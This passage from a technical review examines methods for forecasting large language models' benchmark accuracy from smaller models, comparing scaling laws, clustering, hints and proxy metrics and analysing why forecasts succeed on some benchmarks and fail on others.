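Krajewski and colleagues tested how large the small models must be to give accurate forecasts by varying the compute cutoff between the models used for fitting and the models whose accuracy they forecast. They started with a cutoff of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10%. For each benchmark and method, they estimated the cutoff at which success becomes more likely than failure.

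The paper plots these thresholds but doesn't list their values. The direct law generally needed the least compute, followed closely by the broken law, and the two-step methods needed much more. At the accuracies of Apple's target models, the 10% criterion allows an error of about 9 points on SciQ but only about 1 point on LBPP, so part of the difference between benchmarks comes from the criterion.

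The fitted constants show roughly how much compute a model needs before each benchmark provides useful data. The table groups the benchmarks by the compute at which the direct law's curve passes 5 points above chance, the minimum the researchers set for including a model in most of their fits.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Benchmarks that pass 5 points above chance |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹⁸ | SciQ, LAMBADA, ARC-Easy, PIQA |
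| 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | HellaSwag |
| 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | HumanEval, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, WebQS |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Winogrande, GSM8K |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | LBPP |

The thresholds for a successful forecast must be higher than these values, because fitting a line takes several data points. Even so, a developer whose largest small model used 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs would have almost no data to fit on Winogrande, GSM8K or LBPP. The researchers had to lower the minimum to 2 points so that LBPP would have enough models.

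Rising above chance at low compute doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's forecast will be accurate. HellaSwag rises above chance at about a tenth of the compute that ARC-Challenge needs, but its forecast error was four times as large. Once enough models score above chance, the shape of the curve near the top seems to matter more, and HellaSwag's accuracy there was lower than the direct law predicted.

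### Training on C4 alone

The group trained a second set of models on C4 only, to check whether the law depends on the training text. They used 44 amounts of compute between 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with 20 tokens per parameter throughout. Accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance on 8 of the 12 benchmarks, and the researchers report that the law fitted all 8 about as well as before.

The C4 models stayed at chance on the math and code tests (GSM8K, HumanEval and LBPP). At least one of the other nine benchmarks must also have failed to exceed 10 points. A developer with only the C4 models would have concluded that GSM8K shows no trend, but the models trained on the mixture with math solved more than half of its problems.

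The C4 runs are weaker evidence than the main experiment because they test only the fit. They end at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where the main fit also stopped, and the group trained no larger models on C4 to test a forecast.

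## Forecasts of mathematics, code and hard reasoning benchmarks

Most forecasts so far cover multiple-choice benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts were off by 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, where the model has to write the answer itself. Patel and colleagues note that developers increasingly judge models on hard reasoning tasks, which makes tests with written answers more important.

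### Why written answers are harder to forecast

Small models solve almost none of these problems. In the Delphi series, every model below 10²² FLOPs solves between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K. A model with a true accuracy of 1% gets about 13 of the 1,319 test questions right in one pass, give or take 4, so it can easily outscore a model whose true accuracy is a third higher. Lucky guesses are rare, so nearly every correct answer comes from solving the problem. Several of the methods below therefore let the small models try each problem many times.

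A single wrong step usually makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The model solves 0.4% of such problems at 50% accuracy per step, about 6% at 70%, about 43% at 90% and about 66% at 95%. As accuracy per step improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

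Task loss also predicts accuracy less well here, because it is measured on a single reference solution and most problems have many correct ones. A model can solve a problem differently while giving the reference wording a low probability.

### GPT-4 and HumanEval

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its HumanEval performance, based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The law was

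−mean[log(pass rate)] = α / C^k

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, the mean is over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Apple's direct law has nearly the same form, but it averages over the problems before taking the logarithm.

The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the law can't include a problem that one of the small models never solves. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and split the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

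These forecasts predict the mean logarithm of the pass rate, which isn't enough to calculate the HumanEval score. For example, pass rates of 90% and 10% average 50%, but the mean of their logarithms corresponds to 30%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole benchmark, and the report doesn't forecast that figure.

### Grouping questions by how their pass rates rise

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of difficulty groups to whole benchmarks. The ByteDance team trained nine models of the same design, with 122 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the eight smaller ones to forecast the performance of the largest. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 27 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, which had 12 billion parameters.

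Each small model attempts every question 100 times, and the researchers average its pass rate over three neighboring checkpoints to reduce noise. Every question then has a list of pass rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. A clustering algorithm puts questions with similar lists into groups of at least ten. Questions that resemble too few others, or that no small model ever solves, stay ungrouped as outliers.

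For each group, the researchers fit accuracy directly to compute:

Acc(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−a/C^b − c)

Here g is the level of guessing, a and b set how accuracy rises, and c sets a ceiling below 100%. This is Apple's direct law with a ceiling, except that the forecaster also fits g. Xu and colleagues apply it to groups because their derivation holds only for questions of similar difficulty. They keep only groups whose fitted curve clearly rises and whose ceiling is at least 37% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

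The last step uses a curve to convert the forecast for the kept questions into a forecast for the whole benchmark. The researchers plot each small model's accuracy on the kept questions against its accuracy on the full benchmark and draw a smooth curve through the points, fixed at 0% and 100%. They also include one outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, as an extra point.

### Results for the 70B model

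Two of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K and TriviaQA, are also on Apple's list. MATH has competition problems, BBH has difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, MBPP has short Python tasks, and AGIEval has exam questions written for people. DROP has questions about a passage, and answering them often requires arithmetic. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The table gives the true accuracy in percent and the errors in percentage points.

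| Benchmark | True accuracy | Clustering | Through loss | Direct, exponential | Direct, pass rates | Direct, broken law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 81.7 | 0.47 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 3.51 | 13.05 |
| MATH | 48.0 | 0.79 | 6.95 | 3.86 | 8.80 | 5.88 |
| DROP | 76.8 | 1.05 | 5.37 | 4.11 | 0.26 | 1.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.3 | 1.39 | 5.55 | 3.72 | 2.74 | 7.42 |
| AGIEval | 58.2 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 6.00 | 6.78 | 0.82 |
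| TriviaQA | 80.7 | 1.97 | 5.81 | 0.68 | 4.00 | 5.86 |
| MBPP | 68.0 | 2.42 | 5.52 | 1.75 | 7.34 | 2.55 |
| GSM8K | 88.6 | 2.68 | 9.39 | 4.00 | 6.71 | 4.23 |
| Average | | 1.55 | 5.29 | 3.10 | 5.02 | 5.17 |

Clustering gives the best forecast on only four of the eight benchmarks, but its largest error is 2.68 points. Each of the other methods is off by 6 points or more on at least one benchmark.

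The forecast through loss has the highest average error and misses six benchmarks by more than 5 points. It uses a general training or validation loss, so the result doesn't show how well the benchmark-specific task loss that Bhagia and colleagues prefer would work. Apple's comparison covered only multiple-choice tests, but a simple direct law also did better than a forecast through loss on these benchmarks with written answers.

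Xu and colleagues report the share of questions they kept for three benchmarks: 94% of MMLU-Pro, 77% of MATH and 53% of BBH. On MATH, many of the questions they set aside are hard ones that small models almost never solve. On BBH, some have pass rates that rise and fall as compute grows. BBH still has the best forecast, so a benchmark can be predictable as a whole even when almost half of its questions aren't.

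On GSM8K, by contrast, the researchers' accuracy forecast for the questions they kept was within 0.31 points of the actual result. Almost all of the 2.68-point error on the full benchmark came from converting that forecast into one for all the questions.

### How far to trust the 1.55 points

The average error rises from 1.55 to 2.65 points without Qwen2-72B. The next table gives the errors without it, and the error of a much cruder forecast that assumes the new model will score the same as Qwen2-72B. The outliers are the questions that fitted no group, before the researchers removed any whole groups.

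| Benchmark | Outliers | Clustering without Qwen2-72B | Copying Qwen2-72B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 34% | 0.97 | 1.59 |
| MATH | 6% | 3.99 | 5.06 |
| DROP | 20% | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4% | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| AGIEval | 12% | 4.98 | 5.96 |
| TriviaQA | 12% | 2.38 | 3.57 |
| MBPP | 22% | 1.59 | 3.60 |
| GSM8K | 7% | 3.10 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 2.65 | 2.62 |

Copying the scores of a public model of similar size would have beaten all four rival methods and matched clustering without Qwen2-72B. The full method, which includes Qwen2-72B, is still clearly better than copying. But if a developer's next model will be stronger than any public one, the developer has no comparable model to add, so the 2.65 obtained without Qwen2-72B is the fairer estimate.

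The forecast error also depends heavily on the method's details. When ordinary k-means replaces Xu and colleagues' own clustering algorithm, the average error is 3.06 points, about the same as with the simple exponential law. Without a rule for setting groups aside, it is 2.61 points. Xu and colleagues made these comparisons on the same 70B model they were forecasting, so their recommended version benefits somewhat from hindsight.

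The researchers say they kept the results of the target 70B model out of the clustering, but an appendix describes nine pass rates per question, and they had only eight small models. The nine may be a mistake, but if the ninth rate came from the 70B model, the published errors are too low.

Two further tests gave larger errors. Xu and colleagues used the same question groups to forecast the scores of a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network (here 32 billion parameters) for each token. The average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, with errors of 8.11 on MBPP, 5.29 on BBH and 5.24 on DROP. They also forecast the 70B model's scores after training on another trillion tokens of higher-quality text, a common last stage of pretraining. The average error was 2.18 points, and the forecast was 3.67 points too high on MATH and 4.76 too low on TriviaQA. They suggest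 that the new text was closely related to some benchmarks and of little use for others.

For a benchmark that takes a million tokens to run once, 100 attempts use only about 0.002% as much compute as training the 12B model. But the small models used for the forecast must still be fairly large. A developer forecasting a model of about 10 billion parameters might have none above 2 billion, and the researchers expect poor results in that case because too many questions would still have pass rates near zero.

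### Equal loss, unequal accuracy

Xu and colleagues blame the poor forecasts through loss on the assumption behind every link function that two models with the same loss will have the same accuracy. They show that this fails on C-Eval, where smaller models can score higher than larger ones at the same training loss. (C-Eval is presumably the well-known set of Chinese exam questions, although the paper cites a similarly named test of text generation.) The assumption also fails on GSM8K, where models trained with a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, always score worse at a given loss than models trained at a constant rate.

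The researchers suggest that a smaller model generalizes better because it needs more training steps to reach a given loss, and that a low learning rate favors memorizing over generalizing. They test neither idea, and the evidence for each mismatch is a plot for a single benchmark.

If the mismatches are common, step 2 will have errors even when the loss forecast is perfect. A developer who fits the link between loss and accuracy to small models trained at a constant learning rate, then applies it to a target model whose learning rate has decayed, will overestimate the target's accuracy on GSM8K. Bhagia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by finishing the learning-rate decay of OLMo 2 7B before they tested it, but they still fitted their link to checkpoints from the middle of training.

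The mismatches may not explain the errors in the table. The C-Eval result implies that a link fitted to small models should overestimate a large model's accuracy, but on MATH and MMLU-Pro the forecast through loss underestimated how high accuracy would go. Either model size has the opposite effect on those benchmarks, or something else caused the errors, such as small models that didn't provide enough information to determine the link.

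*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports contrasting results. Its runs differ in size and in how they stretch a limited supply of training text, but their benchmark scores all fall on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. The benchmarks include GSM8K and HumanEval, but the score on those two is the loss on the correct answer, because accuracy at this scale is close to zero. The accuracy results are an average over five easier benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because a single general loss may well predict the probability a model assigns to a correct solution without predicting how often the model produces one.

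### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

Patel and colleagues replace general loss with measurements taken on worked solutions. They give the model a solution written by an expert, usually a stronger language model, and compare the model's predictions at each token with the token the expert wrote. They use ten measures, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, how highly it ranks and how spread out the predictions are. Averaging each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, yields 80 proxy metrics. The proxies can improve while accuracy is flat, because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the earlier ones.

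To test them as forecasts, the researchers used a single training run, that of the Allen Institute's OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. For each benchmark they picked one of the 80 proxies by fitting on the first half of the early checkpoints and seeing which proxy extrapolated best to the second half. The errors are in points:

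| Benchmark | Expert proxy | Validation loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

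On the 0-to-1 scale that Patel and colleagues use, the average error is 0.024 for the proxies and 0.059 for validation loss. The proxies do better on five of the ten benchmarks. The researchers describe them as comparable to the best alternative on the other five, which is hard to accept for ARC-Easy (4.9 points against 0.1) or OpenBookQA (6.9 against 0.0). Each benchmark's figure is also the error of one prediction at one checkpoint, so an error of zero is probably partly luck.

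The comparison seems to cover only step 2. Patel and colleagues describe extending the curve from proxy to accuracy and reading it at the final checkpoint, where they can measure the proxy directly. A real forecast would also have to predict the proxy.

All ten of these benchmarks are multiple-choice. For six harder benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions and olympiad programming, the researchers extrapolated the proxies over about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range. They didn't convert those proxies into accuracies, and they say they haven't shown accuracy forecasts for hard reasoning tests.

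A combination of all 80 proxies ranked 18 reasoning models on hard benchmarks that had been held out. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for general loss. It ranged from 0.73 on the two mathematics competitions to 0.88 on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. The ranking can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't predict their scores.

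### Making the benchmark easier with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep accuracy as the measure and change the benchmark, giving the models enough help that even small ones score above zero. The amount of help is the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. The researchers give hints in three ways:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution into the prompt.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden.
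- Logit mixing lets a stronger model influence each token. The evaluated model and a teacher that has seen the solution both score every possible next token, and the researchers add H times the teacher's scores to the model's own.

Accuracy rises smoothly with H. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7% on GSM8K. More help has much the same effect as more compute, and a single law can describe both:

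Acc(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard S-curve, and A and B are its upper and lower limits. F is a floor for models that solve almost nothing. One unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. The forecaster fits the six constants to small models at many hint levels, then sets H to zero and C to the target model's compute.

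A hint is useful only if better models can make better use of it. As a control, the researchers gave models the right answer with probability H. All models that score zero without hints then have identical scores at every hint level, so the extra data don't show which of them is closer to solving the problems.

The main test is to predict the GSM8K score of the Delphi model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, which solves 25.9% of the problems. The hinted law with logit mixing came within 3 points when fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute. A standard law, which fits a plain sigmoid to the same models' unhinted scores, predicted 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

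The standard law doesn't always err in that direction. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to only the three smallest Delphi models, trained with at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, it overshot. On AIME, a fit to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored about 12%. With so few models to fit, small random variations in the data determine whether the curve rises steeply or stays flat.

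| Forecast | Hinted law, error in points | Standard law, error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, largest Delphi model | under 3 | 13 (too low) |
| AIME, Qwen2.5 32B | 3.0 | 88.2 (too high) |
| Median over GSM8K, AIME and HLE | 4.3 | 21 |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very hard expert questions. For AIME and HLE, the researchers average a forecast from masking and a forecast from truncation. On the Delphi models, long-distance forecasts from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation alone were much too high, so the average is accurate there partly because the errors cancel.

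The Delphi result also depended on training extra copies of the small models from different random starting points and averaging the results of three at each amount of compute. Over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the average error was 3.3 points. With a single copy at each amount of compute, it was 10.2 points, not much better than the standard law's error. The standard law may also have been weaker than necessary because it has no floor, so it has to fit scores of 0.5% to 2%, spread over a roughly 300-fold range of compute, as the beginning of a very slow rise.

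Giving a model more attempts is another way to raise its score above zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits laws for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and finds that the choice of k affects how accurately the laws extrapolate. When Van Adrichem and colleagues used k as their hint level, the forecasts were generally better than the standard law's but worse than those from masking and truncation.

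### What nobody has forecast yet

When no small model ever solves a question, Xu and colleagues infer the result from the rest of the benchmark instead of forecasting it directly. Hints can help small models solve some of these questions, but only where someone already has a correct solution. The HLE forecasts cover 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions, partly because the researchers kept only text questions for which they could get a correct solution from GPT-5.5. For questions that the best existing models cannot solve, a developer would need people to write the solutions.

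Forecasts for models that reason at length before answering are scarce. The clustering results are for base models without instruction training, and Xu and colleagues say their theory doesn't properly cover answers that follow a long chain of thought. The AIME and HLE forecasts are for finished models, but they extrapolate over parameter counts within families such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that these families, unlike Delphi, aren't scaling series trained on one recipe, so it is hard to know whether an error comes from the method or from the models. Like Patel and colleagues, they leave forecasts for agentic tasks, where a model takes many actions in a row, to future work.

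OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. None of the leading commercial developers appears to have published such a forecast for a 2026 model. The open project Marin has come closest. *About Delphi*, the model card for its 25-billion-parameter model, describes two-step forecasts of MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Marin extrapolates the loss on correct answers from small Delphi models, then converts it to accuracy using a link fitted to an outside pool of models. The forecasts therefore don't rely on the small models' benchmark scores, which can be near zero. The card gives the error of the general loss forecast but not of the three benchmark forecasts.

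Van Adrichem and colleagues rebuilt the GSM8K forecast this way, using eleven outside models. The link between loss and accuracy was well determined, but errors in the predicted loss still made forecasts from much smaller models inaccurate.

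## What separates predictable benchmarks from unpredictable ones

Bhagia and colleagues used the same small models and the same pair of formulas to forecast OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Their forecast was within 0.6 points on MMLU but missed by 10.4 points on ARC-Challenge. According to Lourie and colleagues, researchers don't yet understand why predictable scaling arises or what conditions are enough to produce it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the OLMo 2 forecasts are a good test of them because only the benchmark changes from one forecast to the next.

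### Checkpoint noise

A model's score moves up and down between neighboring checkpoints even when the model has almost stopped improving. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of models with about a billion parameters. They also trained 20 more models of that size, changing only the random starting values in ten and only the order of the training text in the other ten. Benchmarks with noisier scores between checkpoints also tended to have final scores that differed more across these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoint noise can therefore be used to estimate how much of a score is due to chance without training more models.

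Noise can make a forecast wrong in two ways. Noise in the small models' results distorts the fitted curve, and the resulting error grows the further the forecaster extrapolates. The target model's score is also noisy, so even a perfect curve would miss it slightly.

Bhagia and colleagues measured noise as the standard deviation over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. The table lists this noise alongside their relative errors for the 7B model, and includes BoolQ and Winogrande, which they left out of their main forecasts.

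| Benchmark | Noise in task loss | Noise in accuracy, points | Step 1 error | Step 2 error | Chained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 0.0115 | 0.48 | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 1.86 | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 0.35 | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 0.95 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 0.43 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 0.40 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
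| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 0.32 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 0.24 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 0.16 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

They report that the noise in task loss correlates with the step 2 error at 0.82 for the 7B model and 0.86 for the 13B model. Recomputing the 7B figure from the table gives the same value, but it depends largely on Winogrande, which has by far the highest noise and error. Without Winogrande, the correlation falls to 0.33.

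Developers care most about the chained error, not the step 2 error. Across all ten benchmarks, the correlation between the noise in task loss and the chained error is only 0.32. With so few benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Noise in the loss should affect the loss forecast most directly, but its correlation with the step 1 error is only 0.38.

Noise may still matter despite these weak correlations. BoolQ lowers the correlation with chained error because its two large errors happened to cancel, and the correlation is 0.54 over the eight benchmarks in the main forecasts. The four benchmarks with the least noise have four of the five smallest chained errors. But ARC-Challenge has the largest chained error even though the noise in its loss is below average. CommonsenseQA has the second most accurate link from loss to accuracy even though its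 loss is the third noisiest.

Another problem with this explanation is that noise in the small models would have to grow a great deal during extrapolation to produce the miss on ARC-Challenge. The loss forecast for that benchmark was off by about 0.05, roughly 14 times the noise in its loss.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether noise predicts forecast error on 30 benchmarks, measuring noise across the last 30 checkpoints of the 13B model. Noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error. They point out that a forecast error smaller than the target's own noise must be partly luck. BoolQ is probably an example, because its chained error of 1.8% is at most 1.8 points, while its accuracy noise in the largest small model was 1.9 points.

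A more direct test is to remove some of the noise and see whether the forecast improves. Heineman and colleagues replaced each small model's final loss with an average over its last few checkpoints and forecast the 13B model's task loss again. The error shrank on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. It fell from 4.1% to 2.5% on BoolQ and from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K, so noise was a cause of error on both. On ARC-Easy it stayed at 5.1%, and on ARC-Challenge it went from 8.44% to 8.43%. Averaging removes only the noise between checkpoints, but the ARC results are still good evidence that something else caused the errors there.

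### The number of questions

A benchmark with fewer questions gives a less precise score. The standard error for OLMo 2 7B on OpenBookQA's 500 questions is √(0.494 × 0.506/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling error, points | Forecast error, points | Forecast error divided by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
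| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

The two longest tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, have small forecast errors and the shortest has a fairly large one, which is why Bhagia and colleagues regard those two as the most trustworthy measures of a forecasting method. They call results on short tests inconsistent. But among the tests in between, longer ones don't consistently have smaller errors. PIQA and Social IQa have fewer questions than ARC-Easy, yet their forecasts missed by about a point and ARC-Easy's by 8 points. The correlation between forecast error and the logarithm of the number of questions is −0.50 over all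 eight benchmarks, but only −0.17 without MMLU and HellaSwag.

Sampling error is too small to explain the ARC results. Even for OpenBookQA, the sampling error formula probably overstates the effect on the forecast's accuracy, because the small models and the target model answer the same 500 questions. If those questions are unusually easy, every model's score rises, so the gap between the forecast and the target's score changes much less than the formula suggests.

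More questions don't always make a score steadier. BoolQ has 3,270 questions, more than any of the other benchmarks except MMLU and HellaSwag, but its accuracy is the noisiest of the ten. This is probably because every answer is yes or no, so a slight change in how readily a model answers "yes" can flip many answers at once. Adding questions wouldn't average that out.

Heineman and colleagues found that the quality of a benchmark's questions can matter more than their quantity. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores between different models with the noise in a single model's score from checkpoint to checkpoint. Together, the 16 highest-ranked subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and the score of the model to be forecast was less noisy on them. The researchers suspect that faulty questions lower the ratio in some subjects. Of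 the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, 10 are among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so this evidence is weak.

### Distance from chance and the answer format

Small models that score no better than chance provide no information about when accuracy will rise, which is clearly part of the difficulty with GSM8K. Chance-level scores don't explain the differences between the eight OLMo 2 forecasts, because the largest of the small models scored above chance on every benchmark. That model was about 11 points above chance on MMLU and about 45 points above on ARC-Easy, but the MMLU forecast was much better.

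All eight forecasts use ranked classification. MMLU becomes much harder to forecast in the multiple-choice format, because the model must also match its answer to a letter, a skill called symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) illustrates this with a prompt containing the statement that corn is yellow, followed by a question about corn's color. The model has to find the answer "yellow" and then match it to the letter A.

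Suppose, as a simplification, that a model knows the answers to a share q of four-option questions, can match a share m of those answers to their letters, and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then 25% + 75% × q × m. If q is 40%, accuracy is 25% when m is zero, 40% when m is one half and 55% when m is one. The model knows the same amount in all three cases, so a rapid improvement in m looks like a sudden jump in knowledge.

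Bhagia and colleagues saw such a jump while OLMo 2 was training. Multiple-choice accuracy started at chance, rose rapidly early in training, and then grew steadily. The rapid rise came at about step 70,000 of 928,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 of 596,000 for the 13B model. It came at almost the same time on every benchmark, as one would expect if the models were learning a single skill that all the tests require.

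Those two points correspond to nearly equal amounts of compute, about 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The largest small model used 2.0 × 10²¹, less than a sixth as much. Two models aren't enough to establish a threshold, but this gap in compute helps explain why none of the small models was useful for this forecast.

The researchers therefore fitted the link to checkpoints of the target models. Even then, a sigmoid couldn't describe the whole curve, so they used only checkpoints from the period of steady growth, between steps 170,000 and 450,000 for the 7B model and between 50,000 and 150,000 for the 13B model. The two models followed different curves, so each needed its own link.

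The resulting MMLU forecasts missed by 0.3 points for the 7B model and 0.4 points for the 13B model, but they required about 50% and 25% of the models' training, which left only twofold and fourfold extrapolation. The 7B forecast also benefited from errors that canceled. Given the true task loss, the step from loss to accuracy was off by 3.0%, whereas the final miss of 0.3 points is less than 1% of any accuracy above 30%. Because the method needs a partly trained model, it could help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but not whether to begin one.

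A change in scoring can make multiple-choice accuracy easier to predict. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) listed the options with letters but calculated the probability of the letter and the option text together, so that loss would predict accuracy on questions from the World Values Survey. A sigmoid link between loss and accuracy then had an r² above 0.4 in 16 of 17 regions. That threshold is low, since an r² of 0.4 leaves 60% of the variation unexplained.

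### Wrong answer options

Task loss depends only on the correct answer, but a model's choice depends on the alternatives too. In their study of five model families and twelve benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's score followed compute at four stages of the scoring process:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log-likelihood, log p(correct).
2. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability, p(correct), out of everything the model could have written.
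3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share, p(correct) / Σ p(option).
4. The question counts as right if the correct answer has the largest share, and as wrong otherwise.

The second stage doesn't change the order of the models, so a rank correlation stays the same. The drop from about 90% to 40% of ARC-Challenge questions comes at the third stage, where the wrong options first enter the calculation. For each of three correlation measures, correlations weakened in the same order in at least 82% of the researchers' comparisons.

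Here is an invented question with one correct answer and three wrong ones, W1 to W3, as three models of increasing size might score it:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(correct) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| p(W1) | 0.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| p(W2) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| p(W3) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Loss on the correct answer, −ln p | 4.61 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 33% | 50% |
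| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss on the correct answer falls with every increase in size. But between the small and medium models, the correct answer's probability doubles while W1's nearly quadruples, so the medium model gets the question wrong. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the four shares, also gets worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which some researchers recommend because it changes gradually, doesn't restore predictability, since both depend on the wrong options.

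If the correct answer has more than 50% of the probability across the options, the model is guaranteed to be right. With a smaller share, the result depends on how the rest is split among the wrong options. If the correct answer has 40%, the model is right when the other three options have 20% each and wrong when one of them has 60%.

In the data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues think forecasters might be able to fit a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether those trends would extrapolate accurately.

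They also argue that shifts among wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, because accuracy responds to them nonlinearly. This is only partly convincing, because if W1 gains on the correct answer in some questions and loses ground in others, a test with 14,042 questions will smooth out most of the effect. Even a systematic shift doesn't hurt the forecast if it continues at the same pace, because the link function already accounts for it. The forecast fails when wrong options become more or less competitive in large models than the trend in small models predicts.

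*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of retrieval, in which a model receives relevant documents along with the question, supports the distinction between the two kinds of score. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most for smaller models with less pretraining, but it reduced the error rate most for larger models with more pretraining. This reversal occurred on five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, and it appeared as soon as the score included the wrong options, before the model had to pick an answer.

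Competition between answers is sometimes predictable, though. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a scaling law for how often the correct next token ranks among a model's top predictions. In ordinary text, unlike in a benchmark, nobody has picked the competing tokens to be tempting.

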